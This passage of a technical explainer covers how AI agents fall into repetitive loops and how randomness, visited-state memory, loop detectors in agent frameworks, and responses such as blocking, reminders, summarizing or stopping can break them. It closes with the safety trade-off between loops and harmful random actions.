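The deterministic rule did best in Boxing, Pong and Q*bert, and a noisy rule did best in the other five games. This comparison is biased toward noise, because it sets one deterministic rule against the best of ten noisy ones. The gains in Alien, Enduro and Freeway are at most 10% and could easily be chance with five agents per game. The gains in Breakout (57%) and Kung-Fu Master (37%) are more convincing. In Q*bert, where one wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid, sampling at T = 1 lowered the score by 38%.

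Jang and colleagues suggest that mild noise helps agents escape repetitive loops, but they didn't count loops. They blame the harm from stronger noise on the network's value estimates, which are too optimistic when the agent takes an unlikely action. This explanation doesn't work, because a PPO agent doesn't use its value estimates to choose actions at run time. The estimate for a state is also an average over the policy's usual actions, so worse actions should earn less than the estimate even if it is perfect.

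*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) provides a better comparison between sampling actions and always taking the most probable one. It trained six PPO agents on each of eight Procgen games and ran the same networks both ways on the same new levels, with a uniformly random player as a reference.

| Game | Random player | Sampled | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
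| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the sampled policy scored five times as much as the random player, while the deterministic version of the same policy scored half as much as the random player. In Heist, where each level is scored either 0 or 10, the deterministic agents finished about 5% of new levels and the random player finished 32%. With sampling, the agents did only about as well as the random player. Choosing actions deterministically worked better than sampling for all six agents in FruitBot and for five of the six in BossFight.

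Repeating a failing route is a plausible reason for scores below chance, but Keshari also considers whether duplicate actions could be responsible. Several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. If a policy gives each of three ways of moving left a probability of 0.2 and a single way of moving right 0.3, the deterministic rule moves right even though moving left has a total probability of 0.6. To test this explanation, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. This changed the kind of action on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, yet scores in both games stayed below the random player's. The result makes loops a more likely cause, although Keshari didn't count them.

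These agents trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number, so in many situations they had not yet settled on an action. But longer training did not remove the problem in Heist. After 25 million steps, with some other settings also changed, the deterministic agents still scored below the random player on new levels.

A robotics experiment also suggests that noise helps weaker policies most. In *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), a robot's policy proposed eight short sequences of actions at a raised temperature, and a second network picked the most promising one. This improved an early version of the policy, cutting the average number of attempts from 8.5 to 4.9 in one test, but made two later versions worse. Part of the benefit came from the second network's choice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

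When a deterministic agent gets completely stuck, a little noise can be worthwhile even if it causes some mistakes. *Transformers for Image-Goal Navigation* (2024) describes an agent that has to find the place shown in a photograph. When the agent always chose its most probable action, it endlessly repeated one action or stayed in enclosed spaces. Its developers let it sample from its two most probable actions instead, accepting a slightly higher risk that it would drift from the behavior it had learned to imitate.

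### False reports in the Lockbox

Noise can also change what the agent observes. Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested this in *Probing an Embodied LLM* with the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable joints. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent has to discover these dependencies, and it has 20 attempts to move the target joint.

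The first experiments used a real robot arm controlled by OpenAI's o1. The model received color images, color images with depth, or an exact written description of the joints, with ten trials for each. It solved the puzzle in 80% of trials with all three inputs, but needed 11 steps to reach that rate with color images and 15 with the exact description. A strategy modeled on human problem solving reached 80% in nine steps and eventually solved the puzzle in every trial.

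The model misread the result of its action in about 22% of steps with color images, 27% with depth and 5% with the exact description. This led Zenkri and Brock to suspect that the errors were helping. The physical results alone are weak evidence for that, because each condition had ten trials and the one with the most errors wasn't the fastest.

They then ran 210 simulated trials with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model received a written description of the joints, but with some probability the simulation reported the opposite of what the model's last action had done. These false reports did not change the puzzle itself. They tested seven probabilities from 0 to 60%, with 30 trials each.

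GPT-4o solved 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) when no outcomes were misreported. When 40% were misreported, its success rate was about 2.85 times as high, which corresponds to 20 of 30 trials. Success fell again at higher noise levels. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for the fact that 40% was the best of six noise levels tested, but 30 trials per level are too few to show that 40% is the best level.

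False reports probably help by changing the context. When a joint doesn't move, an accurate report shows the agent the same state again and gives it little reason to try something else, whereas a false report gives it a new situation to respond to. But when 40% of reports are false, each carries at most 0.03 bits of information about the outcome, compared with up to 1 bit for a reliable report. GPT-4o did best with these nearly worthless reports, which suggests it made poor use of accurate ones. The study doesn't report how often an agent that picks joints at random solves the puzzle, which would be a helpful comparison.

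#### Did fewer loops cause the gain?

Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in a trial. About 80% of trials without false reports contained a loop. This share was about 26% lower at the 40% noise level and rose again at higher levels. Across the experiment, more loops were associated with less success (correlation −0.69).

This correlation doesn't show that loops caused the failures. An agent that picks among four joints at random would repeat some sequence of three about three quarters of the time in 20 steps, but less than 20% of the time in ten, so the measure counts many accidental repeats. If a trial ends once the agent succeeds, successful trials are shorter and contain fewer repeats for that reason alone. The higher success rate could then explain the fewer loops, rather than the reverse. Comparing only the first ten steps of every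 trial would largely avoid this problem.

Zenkri and Brock describe their result as evidence for a plausible mechanism. They point out that they tested only OpenAI models that are no longer state of the art, on one version of the puzzle. The robot and the simulation also used different models. Misreporting outcomes would be a poor remedy in practice because the agent can't tell which reports are false and may base later decisions on them. A random action would also change the situation without giving the agent false information.

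### How randomness can replace memory

The agents in the corridor and the guessing game needed randomness because they couldn't remember what they had tried. Results on graph exploration show precisely how far randomness can make up for missing memory. The explorer has to visit every node of a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, like rooms joined by doors.

A random walk picks one of the current node's edges at random at each step. It needs no memory, yet it visits every node of any finite, connected, undirected graph with probability one. *Color Complexity of Recolorable Graph Exploration* (2026) credits this result to Aleliunas, Karp, Lipton, Lovász and Rackoff. If the graph has n nodes and no node has more than d edges, some path of at most n − 1 steps leads from any node to any other. The walk follows that path with probability at least

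(1/d)^(n−1).

It gets a new chance every n − 1 steps, so the probability that it never reaches the node is zero.

This bound greatly overstates how long the walk takes. On a graph with n nodes and m edges, the walk needs at most 2m(n − 1) steps on average to visit every node. For a 10 × 10 grid, which has 180 edges, that is 35,640 steps.

The theorem requires edges that work in both directions and a path between every pair of nodes. If some edges are one-way, a random walk can enter a group of nodes that it can never leave. Even when the walk can always return, one-way edges can make it extremely slow, as in the ten-level tree with a coin toss at every level.

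A deterministic explorer with finite memory can't match this guarantee if the nodes have no labels. It can detect only the numbered exits of its current node and has a fixed number of memory states. As *More efficient periodic traversal in anonymous undirected graphs* (2009) recounts, Budach proved that no such explorer can visit every node of every graph, and Rollik later proved that even a finite team of them can't. *Tree exploration in dual-memory model* (2021) cites a sharper result, that every explorer with k memory states fails to explore some planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing edges) with at most k + 1 nodes. An explorer with six bits of memory, or 64 states, therefore fails on some graph with at most 65 nodes.

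In the simplest case, all nodes of the graph look alike. The explorer's observations then never change, so by the pigeonhole principle its finite memory must enter a cycle. From then on, the explorer repeats a fixed list of exit numbers, and someone who knows the list can build a graph in which following it leads the explorer around a closed route that misses a node.

The theorem rules out a single deterministic machine with fixed memory that can explore all graphs, but such a machine can still explore some of them. *Graph Exploration* (2024) describes a simple machine, designed by Shannon, that could explore any maze on a 5 × 5 grid. The required memory also grows slowly with the size of the graph. Reingold's work shows that on the order of log n bits are enough for every undirected graph with n nodes.

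An explorer can also store information in the environment. Blum and Kozen showed that a finite-memory machine can explore all mazes with two movable pebbles. Neither the random walk nor Reingold's explorer has to detect when it has finished, and detecting this can require more information.

Learned agents usually see more than numbered exits, so these worst cases don't predict how often they get stuck. But the same choice between randomness and memory also arises in practice. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) tests learned planning policies both by sampling their actions and by always choosing the most probable next state, and only the deterministic version needs a list of visited states to avoid cycles.

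### Where randomness is needed

Epsilon-greedy adds the same amount of noise everywhere, but an agent without memory needs randomness only when its observation is ambiguous. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, prove this for partially observable problems with finitely many states, observations and actions. Let U be the set of observations that can come from more than one state, and A the set of actions. Some optimal memoryless policy is deterministic outside U and has at most

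|U| × (|A| − 1)

degrees of freedom in its randomness, where |U| and |A| are the sizes of the sets. The factor is |A| − 1 because the last probability follows from the others. The result covers both discounted and long-run average reward. For average reward, the researchers assume that each policy has a single set of long-run state frequencies that doesn't depend on where the agent starts.

The three-cell corridor has one ambiguous observation and two actions, so the bound is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. The one number to choose is the probability of going right. If every observation identifies the state, U is empty, the bound is zero, and the theorem reduces to the familiar result that an optimal policy can be deterministic.

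Montúfar and colleagues also describe a maze with 13 cells, ten observations and four actions. Cells 3 and 9 look alike but need different moves, so every deterministic memoryless policy loops without reaching the reward. Two of the ten observations are ambiguous, which limits the randomness to 2 × 3 = 6 of a possible 30 degrees of freedom. Epsilon-greedy would also add noise at the other eight observations, where it cannot help and may do harm.

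When an observation is ambiguous, the agent may also need to randomize over only a few of the available actions. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) summarizes later bounds under which this number is at most the number of states compatible with the observation. If two states look alike, the agent has to mix at most two actions, even if 18 are available.

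These results are hard to apply directly because a designer often doesn't know which observations are ambiguous. In a new level, almost every observation may be ambiguous, for the reason Ghosh and colleagues gave.

Memory can shrink the set U. In the 13-cell maze, an agent that remembers enough of its route to tell cell 3 from cell 9 no longer has to randomize its actions in those cells.

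## Detecting a loop and breaking it

The memory that makes randomness unnecessary can be outside the agent. A loop detector is a procedure separate from the policy that checks the record of states, text or actions and flags repetition without progress. Exact repetition is easy to detect. It is harder to tell a loop from useful repetition, and harder still to get a stuck agent to do something better once the loop is detected.

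### Step limits

The simplest safeguard ends a run after a fixed number of actions. It doesn't depend on detecting repetition, so it also ends loops that every other detector misses. But an agent that repeats one failing command uses all its allowed actions before it is stopped, and a long run that is making progress is stopped at the same point. The limit also has to cover the whole cycle. Of the 68 unlimited loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed in published agent code, 19 could also fill the model's context window, because every round adds to the stored messages.

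*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. The existing limits on steps and consecutive reads were too coarse to catch the loop, so the developers added a detector that compares individual actions.

### A table of visited states

A program that can recognize states exactly can store each one in a table and check whether the next is already there. For a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment, a single match proves that the agent is in a cycle. The program can prevent cycles by forbidding moves to states in the table.

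Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, tested this rule on planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They trained neural networks on small problems to estimate V(s), roughly the number of steps from state s to the goal. Their main training loss penalizes the network wherever it violates

V(s) ≥ 1 + min V(s′),

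where the minimum runs over the states one step away. The agent always moves to the neighboring state with the lowest value. If the inequality held everywhere, the agent could never loop, because each move would lower the value by at least 1. On larger problems the inequality can fail, and then the agent may get stuck.

Random choices would also have helped the agent avoid cycles, but the researchers left them out because noise makes the results less clear. They ran each policy alone and then with a table of visited states, so that the agent moved to the lowest-valued neighbor it had not yet visited. A run failed if no unvisited neighbor remained or if it took more than 1,000 steps.

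| Domain | Problems | Solved by the policy alone | Solved with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 28 | 0 | 17 |
| Reward | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| Spanner | 41 | 24 | 30 |
| Visitall | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Four other domains | 171 | 171 | 171 |
| Total | 269 | 209 | 243 |

In Logistics, trucks and airplanes carry packages between cities. For the 15 solved problems where a conventional planner could find the shortest plan, the agent took 3,665 steps in total, 9.7 times the optimal 377. The network could not represent some necessary facts, such as which city a package is in while it is inside a vehicle. When the researchers added such facts to the state description, the agent solved all 28 problems with the table but only 4 without it.

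The table therefore lets an agent keep searching when its values are wrong, but the search can be very inefficient. The table also can't make every policy succeed. When the agent was trained with a stricter loss that requires exact distances to the goal, the table raised the total number of problems solved from 165 to 199, but the agent solved none of the 20 block-stacking problems with or without it.

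In the corridor with the false peak, the table would send the agent from cell 3 to cell 4 and then to the goal. It would fail in the six rooms, because the agent goes from A to E, where both doors lead to rooms it has already visited, C and D. The door to the goal is in D, but the rule forbids returning there.

Under state aliasing, the program can store only observations, so it can mistake progress for a loop. In the T-shaped maze, every corridor cell looks the same, so an agent walking steadily toward the junction would trigger the alarm at every step.

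### Hashes of recent actions

A language-model agent's transcript grows with every action, so its full state doesn't repeat before the context is full. Practical detectors therefore compare actions. Many hash each tool call into a short fingerprint that is always the same for identical calls and almost always different for different ones.

In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, the harness hashes each tool call's name and arguments and keeps the 20 most recent hashes. It catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. If such a rule counts any three occurrences of a hash in the window, consecutive or not, it also detects cycles of up to nine actions. In a cycle of ten, the third occurrence comes 20 steps after the first, when the first has already dropped out of the window.

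### A pattern detector on a ten-action log

The following detector looks for a block of one to four actions that has just occurred three times in a row.

```
log = empty list

after each action:
    append (tool, arguments) to log
    for k = 1, 2, 3, 4:
        if log has at least 3k entries
           and its last 3k entries are one block of k entries,
               repeated three times:
            report a loop of period k
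```

Suppose an agent exports a calendar, waits for the export to finish, and then tries to add a meeting using a date format the tool doesn't accept.

| Step | Call | Result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start_export() | job 7 started | |
| 2 | job_status(7) | 30% done | |
| 3 | job_status(7) | 70% done | |
| 4 | job_status(7) | finished | period 1 |
| 5 | list_events() | 4 events | |
| 6 | add_event("3 March") | invalid argument | |
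| 7 | list_events() | 4 events | |
| 8 | add_event("3 March") | invalid argument | |
| 9 | list_events() | 4 events | |
| 10 | add_event("3 March") | invalid argument | period 2 |

The alarm at step 10 is correct, because the agent has alternated between the same two calls three times and learned nothing. The alarm at step 4 is false, because the export was progressing and the agent was right to keep checking it. Requiring only two repeats would detect the alternation at step 8 but would also flag the status check at step 3.

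The detector can avoid this false alarm by storing each result along with its call. The three status checks then differ, while the alternation still matches. But the false alarm would return if the status were "running" three times in a row, and the detector would miss the real loop if each error message contained the current time.

A loop detector that compares only calls, and not their results, raises many false alarms. In the CodeGym runs by Chen and colleagues, 24.9% of the Qwen3-8B agent's steps repeated an earlier call and got the same result, while another 10.6% repeated a call and got a new result. Such a detector would wrongly flag the second group, which makes up about 30% of the repeats.

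### Detectors in agent frameworks

OpenHands, an open platform for software-development agents, has a detector that is on by default and can halt the run. According to OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, it looks for five patterns in the history since the user's last message:

- The same action gives the same result at least four times.
- The same action leads to an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
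- Two actions and their results alternate for at least six cycles.
- The agent repeatedly runs into errors about the size of its context window.

The detector ignores timestamps and event numbers, but it treats two actions as equal only if the model's accompanying thought is also the same. An agent that repeats a command but rewords its reason each time could therefore escape detection.

OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many different models, offers *Doom-Loop Detection*, which developers have to turn on and which compares only what the model sends to a tool. With the recommended settings, it records an event when the count of identical calls reaches two, refuses the call at three and ends the run at six. Five identical calls in a single turn count as one, because the model hasn't seen the first result when it makes the other four.

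This detector would treat the export's status check like the failing calendar call. Developers can exempt a tool that is meant to be called repeatedly, or specify which of its inputs the detector should compare. Specifying the inputs also lets the detector catch loops that a new timestamp in every call would otherwise hide.

OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a detector for another agent framework that waits longer before acting. It warns after 10 repeats of a call and blocks after 20, but blocks only if the results are identical too. For commands, it ignores details such as running time and process number. Nothing in the ten-action log would trigger it. It is off by default, and the documentation recommends it for smaller models because the strongest ones rarely need it.

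### Similarity of meaning

None of these rules finds a calendar agent that tries "3 March", then "March 3", then "3rd of March". A detector can look for such rewording by having a neural network turn each action into an embedding, a vector of numbers that is similar for similar meanings. It then computes the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

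It is hard to choose how similar two calls must be to trigger an alarm, because useful work also contains near-repeats. For example, an agent that reads a long file page by page makes calls that differ in a single number. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicates, meaning calls to the same tool with different arguments, where either the results were the same or the arguments differed by a small edit. With the full transcript available, about three quarters of runs contained a near-duplicate, and those runs had about a third lower odds of failure than the others. Runs with an exact loop had 62% higher odds of failure. Near-duplicates are therefore a poor sign of trouble, at least in these tasks.

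### CANDID: rules, then confirmation

Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, combine simple rules with a judgment by the model. Their system controls small computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and respond with clicks and keystrokes. Before each action, it compares the proposed action with the last five and flags it in any of these cases:

- At least two of the five were of the same type and aimed at nearly the same place on the screen.
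- The agent wants to scroll or wait, and has already done so at least twice.
- The agent wants to type the same text or press the same keys for at least the third time.
- The model's last two responses were identical, and a recent action was of the proposed type.
- The proposed action would complete a repeating pattern of two to four actions. For this rule the system looks back over eight actions.

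When a rule flags a possible loop, the system prompts the same model with the task, the recent actions and the current screenshot to check whether the proposed action would continue a loop without progress. The prompt omits the rule that fired to avoid biasing the answer. If the model doesn't confirm the loop, the agent carries out the original action.

When the system detects a loop, the model generates four alternative actions at a temperature of 1, instead of the usual 0.7 for the Qwen models. The system removes invalid actions, duplicates and anything that matches the loop, and doesn't allow the agent to declare the task finished. The model then chooses from the remaining actions. In one example, an agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty, and one of the alternatives was to type the web address.

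CANDID's second control draws four more samples when an agent declares a task finished, and accepts the declaration only if they all agree. Lee and Choi gave each model the controls that suited its typical failures. They tested the agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, with up to 50 steps per task and five runs per setting.

| Model | Controls | Success without CANDID | Success with CANDID |
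|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | loops and completion | 35.31% | 38.80% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | loops only | 32.82% | 34.84% |
| OpenCUA-7B | completion only | 27.21% | 31.05% |

The Qwen3-VL-8B result is the best estimate of what loop control adds by itself, about two percentage points. Lee and Choi also tried written feedback with the 30B model. Telling the model it was in a loop raised success to 36.98%, and written feedback on both loops and completion gave 35.84%. CANDID as a whole clearly did better, but these figures don't show how much better its loop control is than a written warning.

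Loop recovery began on 26.6% of the 30B model's steps and changed the action in 57.1% of those cases, but the average task took only 10% longer. Most tasks in which recovery began still failed, which is unsurprising because agents loop mainly on tasks they find hard.

The rules must not be too sensitive. When they raised a flag after two repeats instead of three, the 8B model's success rate fell to 33.04%, hardly better than without CANDID. The confirmation step evidently didn't remove all the additional false alarms. Lee and Choi also point out that the detector can miss long or irregular cycles.

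### Warning signs before the repetition

A detector that measures the model's internal activity or its token probabilities may give a warning before any action or sentence repeats. Zenghao Duan and colleagues, who built LoopBench, use CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", a standard method for finding a lasting change in a noisy series. It works in three steps:

1. For each sentence i, average the activity in the network's last layer to get a vector h(i). A simple classifier, trained to tell looping text from normal text, turns it into a score x(i) = w · h(i) + b. A positive score suggests a loop.

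2. Add up how far the scores exceed r, the average score in normal text, without letting the sum fall below zero: S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r).

3. Raise an alarm if S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. The threshold depends on the highest S in a sample of normal responses.

Suppose r = −0.5, the threshold is 1.5, and S must exceed it for two sentences.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
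|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The slightly raised score of sentence 2 has little effect, but the high scores from sentence 4 onward push S over the threshold at sentence 5 and trigger the alarm at sentence 6.

The researchers tested the method on statement loops in eight reasoning models. These are the results for five of them:

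| Model | Loops detected early | False alarms in normal responses | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 44.1 sentences |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76% | 34% | 46.2 sentences |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 36.5 sentences |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 44.6 sentences |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 51.4 sentences |

The lead is about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, which is enough time to intervene, but false alarms are a serious problem. The test sets contained equal numbers of looping and normal responses, and loops are usually rarer. If 10% of 1,000 responses loop, the detector for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finds 74 of the 100 loops and also flags 216 of the 900 normal responses, so about three out of four alarms are false. A harmless intervention, such as a brief reminder, may still be worthwhile, but ending the run would not be.

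The choice of r may contribute to the false alarms. Because r is the average score in normal text, S does not tend to fall during normal reasoning. It drifts at random and reaches higher values in longer responses. A larger r would pull S back toward zero, but would also delay the detection of real loops.

#### Falling entropy in terminal agents

In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Keyu Duan, Shieh and colleagues use the entropy of an agent's actions as an early warning of loops. They compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each action's tokens, and it is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. In agents that work through a command line, entropy drifted from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

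Their detector uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the entropies in a window of recent actions with those from runs without loops. The test pairs every recent value with every normal one and counts how often the recent value is lower. If the recent entropies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the normal ones are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 pairs. If both groups came from the same distribution, a count of 11 or 12 would occur in 2 of 35 cases, or about 6%.

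That calculation assumes independent values. Consecutive actions in a run depend on each other, and the detector repeats the test as the run goes on, so its real false-alarm rate will be higher unless developers calibrate it on normal runs.

Entropy is also an incomplete signal. In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026), the entropy of generated text fluctuated well before a loop began. Keeping entropy fairly high made exact loops rarer, but the models still repeated templates and ideas.

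*Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses a different kind of entropy and triggers its alarm under almost the opposite condition. It measures how evenly an agent has used its tools over a recent window, and signals a "meltdown" when this entropy is high and has just jumped. The definition of a meltdown includes looping over the same calls, but such loops usually lower the entropy. Using four tools equally gives 2 bits, alternating between two gives 1, and repeating one gives 0. The alarm may detect an agent that switches aimlessly between tools, but it would miss the simplest loops.

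### Responses to an alarm

Chen and colleagues tried several responses to loops on the same agent, Qwen3-8B in CodeGym. The table also includes raising the temperature for the whole run, which doesn't require a detector.

| Response | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Block the repeated call | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
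| Remind the model | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23,200 |
| Have the model criticize its own work | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24,100 |
| End the run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21,600 |
| Temperature 0.7 throughout | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 | 18,500 |

None of the responses helped this agent much. Temperature 0.7 had the highest success rate despite having more loops, but with 300 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

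#### Forbidding the repeated action

The blocker refuses to run a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. The loop rate in the table includes those refusals. If we count only calls that ran, the rate fell to 5.7%, so the blocker worked. But the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and it had to write each refused call in full.

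Blocking can also do harm because the earlier result may be out of date. In the ten-action log, this kind of blocker would return "30% done" for the second and third status checks, and the agent might wait forever for an export that had already finished.

Forbidding an action works better if the agent has a good alternative. After Chen and colleagues trained the agent against loops, adding the blocker reduced the share of tasks in which the agent executed a repeated call, from 6.1% to 1.3%. CANDID finds alternatives by sampling four actions when its loop recovery begins. All four were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in 8.4%. The samples differed mostly in details such as where to click, since all four were the same type of action in 84% of cases.

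#### Telling the model

A message about the loop sometimes works very well. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that uses an open model to run a pipeline for processing DNA-sequencing data. The model often repeated a tool call when it should have finished. A message that made it write a summary stopped the repetition in 12 of 14 cases, and a limit on calls ended the other two.

A reminder didn't help the CodeGym agent and helped small computer-use agents only a little. After Lee and Choi told the 30B model that it was looping, it repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases.

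The difference may be in what the model has to do next. In *RADAgent*, it only had to stop and summarize. In the statement loops where Zenghao Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction, it also only had to conclude. A computer-use agent has to find a different way to reach its goal, and it can't learn how from a message that it is looping.

#### Summarizing the context

In experiments by Keyu Duan and colleagues, the harness used entropy to detect loops. When it detected one, it either summarized the context or raised the temperature. A summary can remove the repeated text that a model would otherwise copy.

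| Model | Loop rate without a response | With adaptive temperature | With summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |

Adaptive temperature prevented more loops than summarizing did in both models, though each method prevented fewer than half. The effect on task success was different. Summarizing was more stable and better preserved the accuracy of strong models.

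Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their agent looped in 29.0% of tasks with the full transcript and 57.3% when the harness summarized it. But that harness summarized at a fixed length, whether or not the agent was stuck, and this often removed the record of what the agent had already tried. In a direct test, the agent repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the record of that call was in the context and in 48.8% when it wasn't.

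A summary should therefore remove the repetition but keep a record of what failed. That may not be enough, since the agent still looped in 62.7% of tasks when its summaries listed the actions it had tried. OpenClaw has a separate guard, on by default, that checks the first three calls after a summary and ends the run if the calls and their results are identical.

#### Raising the temperature briefly

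A brief increase in temperature affects only the steps where the agent is stuck, so the rest of the run keeps its normal precision. CANDID gives some support for this approach. When Lee and Choi sampled and selected alternatives on every step instead of only after an alarm, the 30B model's success rate fell from 35.31% to 23.48%, and many more runs used up all their steps. That experiment changed how the agent chose among actions as well as how many it sampled, so it isn't a direct test of temperature.

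A brief increase also has to come before self-reinforcement has made the next repetition nearly certain.

#### Restarting

Restarting the agent from a point before the loop removes all the repeated text. In the example where the escape probability halves on every pass, restarting after each pass would keep it at its initial 0.1, so the agent would escape after ten passes on average.

Restarting the agent from an earlier point breaks the loop only if something differs after the restart, since a deterministic agent would otherwise enter the same loop. The harness can change the random seed, raise the temperature or add a note about what failed. The agent loses any useful work done since the restart point, and the restart doesn't undo actions such as sending emails.

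#### Handing over or stopping

The harness can also hand the problem to a stronger model or a person. In OpenRouter's system, developers can have a stronger model take the next turn before the usual model resumes, with a limit on how often this happens. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, the harness asks the user to choose "Allow" or "Break". "Allow" permits the action once and then turns detection back on, while "Break" adds a guidance message to the conversation.

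A person can recognize at once that repeated status checks are harmless, a judgment that is difficult to write into a rule. But people have limited attention, and an early-warning detector whose alarms are mostly false would soon exhaust it, so it makes sense to try automatic responses first.

Stopping the run always ends the loop, but it gives up runs that might have recovered. In the CodeGym experiment, stopping reduced token use by about 10% and lowered success from 25.1% to 21.7%. A drop of that size could be due to chance, but some loss is expected because 15% of the untrained agent's looping runs still succeeded. Stopping is best used as the last of several responses. OpenRouter warns that blocking a call without later stopping the run lets a model keep retrying the call until some other limit ends the run.

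### Loops that need no randomness

The table of visited states failed in the six rooms because it forbade the agent to go back. A less strict rule counts how often the agent has used each door in each room. The agent takes the least-used door, and the policy decides only when there is a tie. Starting from A, its route is

A, B, C, D, E, C, B, A, B, C, D, F.

It reaches the goal in 11 moves without randomness. An agent that follows the old policy but takes the door to F with probability 0.1 needs 31 moves on average.

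This rule reaches the goal in any finite, deterministic environment where the goal remains reachable from every state the agent can enter. If a run never ended, the agent would visit at least one state infinitely often. Because it always takes the least-used exit, it would use every exit from that state infinitely often and so visit every neighboring state infinitely often. The same argument applies to their neighbors, and eventually to the goal. But reaching the goal ends the run, so every run must end. The random walk has a similar guarantee and needs no memory, whereas this rule needs a counter for every exit.

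A deterministic detector can break a loop if it recognizes the repeated situation and can try a manageable list of alternatives that includes a way to the goal. Such a detector would work for the false peak in the value estimates and for the agent that repeats a wrong label in the guessing game. In the Wikipedia game, the harness could hide links that the model has already followed from the current page. This would have ended Gemini 3's alternation between Bawal and Rewari, although the model might still not have found its target.

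Many loops of language-model agents don't meet these conditions. Ruling out one wrong tool call, such as one with the date "3 March", leaves countless others. If the agent repeats the same idea in new words, the detector may not recognize the repetition. Breaking such a loop requires a better next action, which could come from more specific feedback, further training, or random sampling after the loop is detected. If no action can succeed, for example because a tool is offline, only a limit ends the loop.

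## The safety trade-off between unpredictability and getting stuck

Randomness frees a stuck agent by making it take an action it would not otherwise take, and that action is sometimes harmful. A deterministic agent avoids this risk wherever its usual choice is safe, but it may repeat that choice forever. The right amount of randomness depends mainly on how bad it is to stay in the loop compared with the damage the agent could do while escaping.

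### One harmful action in a thousand

Suppose an agent keeps repeating a harmless action. At temperature T = 1, it repeats that action with probability 0.899, takes a useful exit with probability 0.1 and takes a harmful action with probability 0.001. Both the useful exit and the harmful action end the loop. As before, changing the temperature raises each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1.

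| Temperature | Average steps to leave | Leaves by the harmful action | Still looping after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never leaves | never | 100% |
| 0.5 | 82 | 0.01% | 54% |
| 1 | 9.9 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 9% | almost none |

The useful exit is 100 times as likely as the harmful action at T = 1, but only 10 times as likely at T = 2. In general, the chance of leaving by the harmful action is

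1 / (1 + 100^(1/T)).

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 saves about six steps but makes harm nine times as likely. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is compared with an extra step. If the harmful action is as bad as k extra steps, the best temperature is the one that minimizes the average number of steps plus k times the chance of harm. Of the three positive temperatures, T = 2 is best if k is below about 76, as it might be for a spoiled draft. T = 0.5 is best if k is above about 7,300, and a deleted customer database would be far above that. T = 1 is best in between.

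The example makes high temperatures look safer because it has only one harmful action. Suppose there are 100 harmful actions, each with probability 0.00001. Their total probability is still 0.001 at T = 1, but at T = 2 half of all exits are harmful. This version is probably closer to practice, since real agents can usually do damage in many ways, each very unlikely.

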